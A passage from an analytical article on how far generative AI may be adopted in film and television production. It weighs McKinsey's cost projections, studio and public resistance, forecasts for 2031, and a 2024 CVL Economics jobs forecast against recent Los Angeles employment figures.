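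Studios also depend on software they have used for decades, such as Autodesk's Maya for animation and Foundry's Nuke for compositing, and have written thousands of small programs to connect it. A new AI tool has to work with all of this. But that dependence can also speed up adoption, because the makers of the established software can add AI in a routine update, which may bring it to studios that would never approve an unknown start-up's website. Nuke already includes CopyCat, the tool that learns an artist's corrections from a few frames.

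McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* suggests computer-generated imagery as a precedent for slow adoption, noting that *Jurassic Park*, whose effects changed the industry, came out nearly two decades after Industrial Light & Magic was founded. This overstates the delay, because the company began in 1975 with *Star Wars*, whose effects relied mostly on physical models. Its first well-known computer-generated sequence was in *Star Trek II* in 1982, 11 years before *Jurassic Park*. If generative AI took 11 years from *El Eternauta* in 2025, its equivalent of *Jurassic Park* would arrive in 2036. But one precedent can't settle the date, and AI tools are improving much faster than computer graphics did in the 1980s.

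Public hostility can stop a project. In May 2026 Amazon MGM approved *Punky Duck*, an animated series made with the help of AI. The director abandoned it two days later after receiving death threats, according to The Economist. Established film-makers can also refuse to take part. Guillermo del Toro, who made *Frankenstein* for Netflix, has said he would "rather die" than use generative AI.

### How much money would AI save?

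Nobody has yet shown that AI makes a whole big-budget production much cheaper. Sarandos said the AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* took half the time and money, but, as with *El Eternauta*, the comparison is presumably with an estimate. A journalist from *The Economist* watched Eline van der Velden, the creator of the AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood, generate a ten-second arrest scene in four minutes. She estimated that filming it on location would have taken half a day. However, a professional clip would have needed more AI takes.

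McKinsey's figures are more modest. The consultancy interviewed more than 20 media leaders, who saw potential for productivity gains of 5 to 10 percent in specific uses, mostly before filming. It also projects that about $10 billion of US spending on original content in 2030 will be "addressable" by AI, meaning that AI could affect the work it pays for. McKinsey doesn't present this amount as a saving.

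McKinsey puts the affected work at about $10 billion, or roughly 20 percent of original content spending, which implies a total of about $50 billion. If AI cut the cost of that work by 10 percent, studios would save $1 billion, or 2 percent of the total. If it halved the cost, as Sarandos says it did for the documentary footage, they would save $5 billion, or 10 percent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in clients taking the subject seriously. Its projection is best read as an estimate of where AI could be useful. In *TV and movies are so expensive to produce*, Lake (2025) already doubted that AI would make a significant financial difference.

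Studios may spend what AI saves them. Sarandos expects Netflix to put its savings into more content, and one of McKinsey's interviewees said computer-generated imagery ended up raising film budgets. Small savings are therefore a poor argument against the forecast. If AI lets a director afford a crowd of 10,000 instead of 500, the film may use a lot of AI and cost as much as before.

### How likely is each version?

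Most major studios will probably have formally approved some use of AI by 2031, because they don't have to approve AI that makes finished images. A coding assistant, a rotoscoping tool or dubbing software would be enough, and many studios have the staff and money to approve one within five years. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) reports that the industry has already moved from experiments to "selective adoption". This forecast is most likely to fail if studios keep tolerating AI without formally approving it.

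A blockbuster in which AI generates half the shots is possible by 2031, but only if artists have tools that let them correct one detail without changing the others and studios know that they can own the results. Pending lawsuits may change which models studios can use. Hollywood's current agreements with actors and writers end in 2030, so nobody yet knows the union terms for a film that starts shooting in 2031. Technical progress has been so fast that the legal and contractual questions could well take longer to settle than the technical ones.

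### Did an earlier forecast come true?

In January 2024, the research firm CVL Economics made a similar forecast that can now be checked. It predicted that generative AI would probably affect 21.4 percent of US film, television and animation jobs, or about 118,500, by 2026. The Animation Guild and three other groups commissioned the study, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact “Demands Urgent Attention”*.

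CVL counted a job as "affected" if AI was likely to change enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If three artists each spend half their time on rotoscoping and AI takes over that work, the remaining work would fill one and a half jobs. The studio could merge the three jobs into two, or keep all three artists and give them other work. All three jobs could count as affected, even though the studio had cut one or none.

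CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries between 17 November and 22 December 2023. They were well placed to know their own plans, but the survey began barely a week after the end of an actors' strike in which AI had been a central issue. The groups that paid for the study mostly represent artists and had a reason to draw attention to the threat. Three quarters of the respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, a surprisingly high figure for 2023, when video generators were still very crude.

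Recent employment data seem at first to match CVL's forecast that AI would affect 39,500 jobs in California. Los Angeles County alone lost 41,000 film and television jobs in three years, about a quarter of the total, according to a column in The Ankler that blames AI. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* also links AI to the loss of 6,700 jobs in the county's film and sound recording industry in the year to May 2026.

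The match is probably a coincidence. Duke University reports that the county's production jobs fell by more than 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026, a decline that began before generative AI was of much use to film crews. Two strikes stopped much of Hollywood's work for months in 2023. Streaming services were also cutting back after years of rapid growth, and some productions moved to places with better tax incentives. Jobs that moved to Georgia or Britain would count as losses in Los Angeles even if no employer had used AI.

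The decline may also continue even without AI. McKinsey projects that US spending on original content will fall by 2 percent a year as buyers turn to sports and licensed programmes, excluding any effects of AI.

The types of jobs lost are better evidence of AI's effect than the total. McKinsey found that AI adoption was slower in physical production, such as building sets and filming, than in the work before and after it. If many of the lost production jobs were on set, less filming is a more likely cause than AI. Concept artists have reported losing work to image generators, so some losses from AI are real, but the county totals don't show how many. A fairer test of CVL's forecast would compare concept artists and rotoscoping artists with drivers and carpenters on the same productions. If the artists' jobs had fallen much faster, AI would be a plausible reason.
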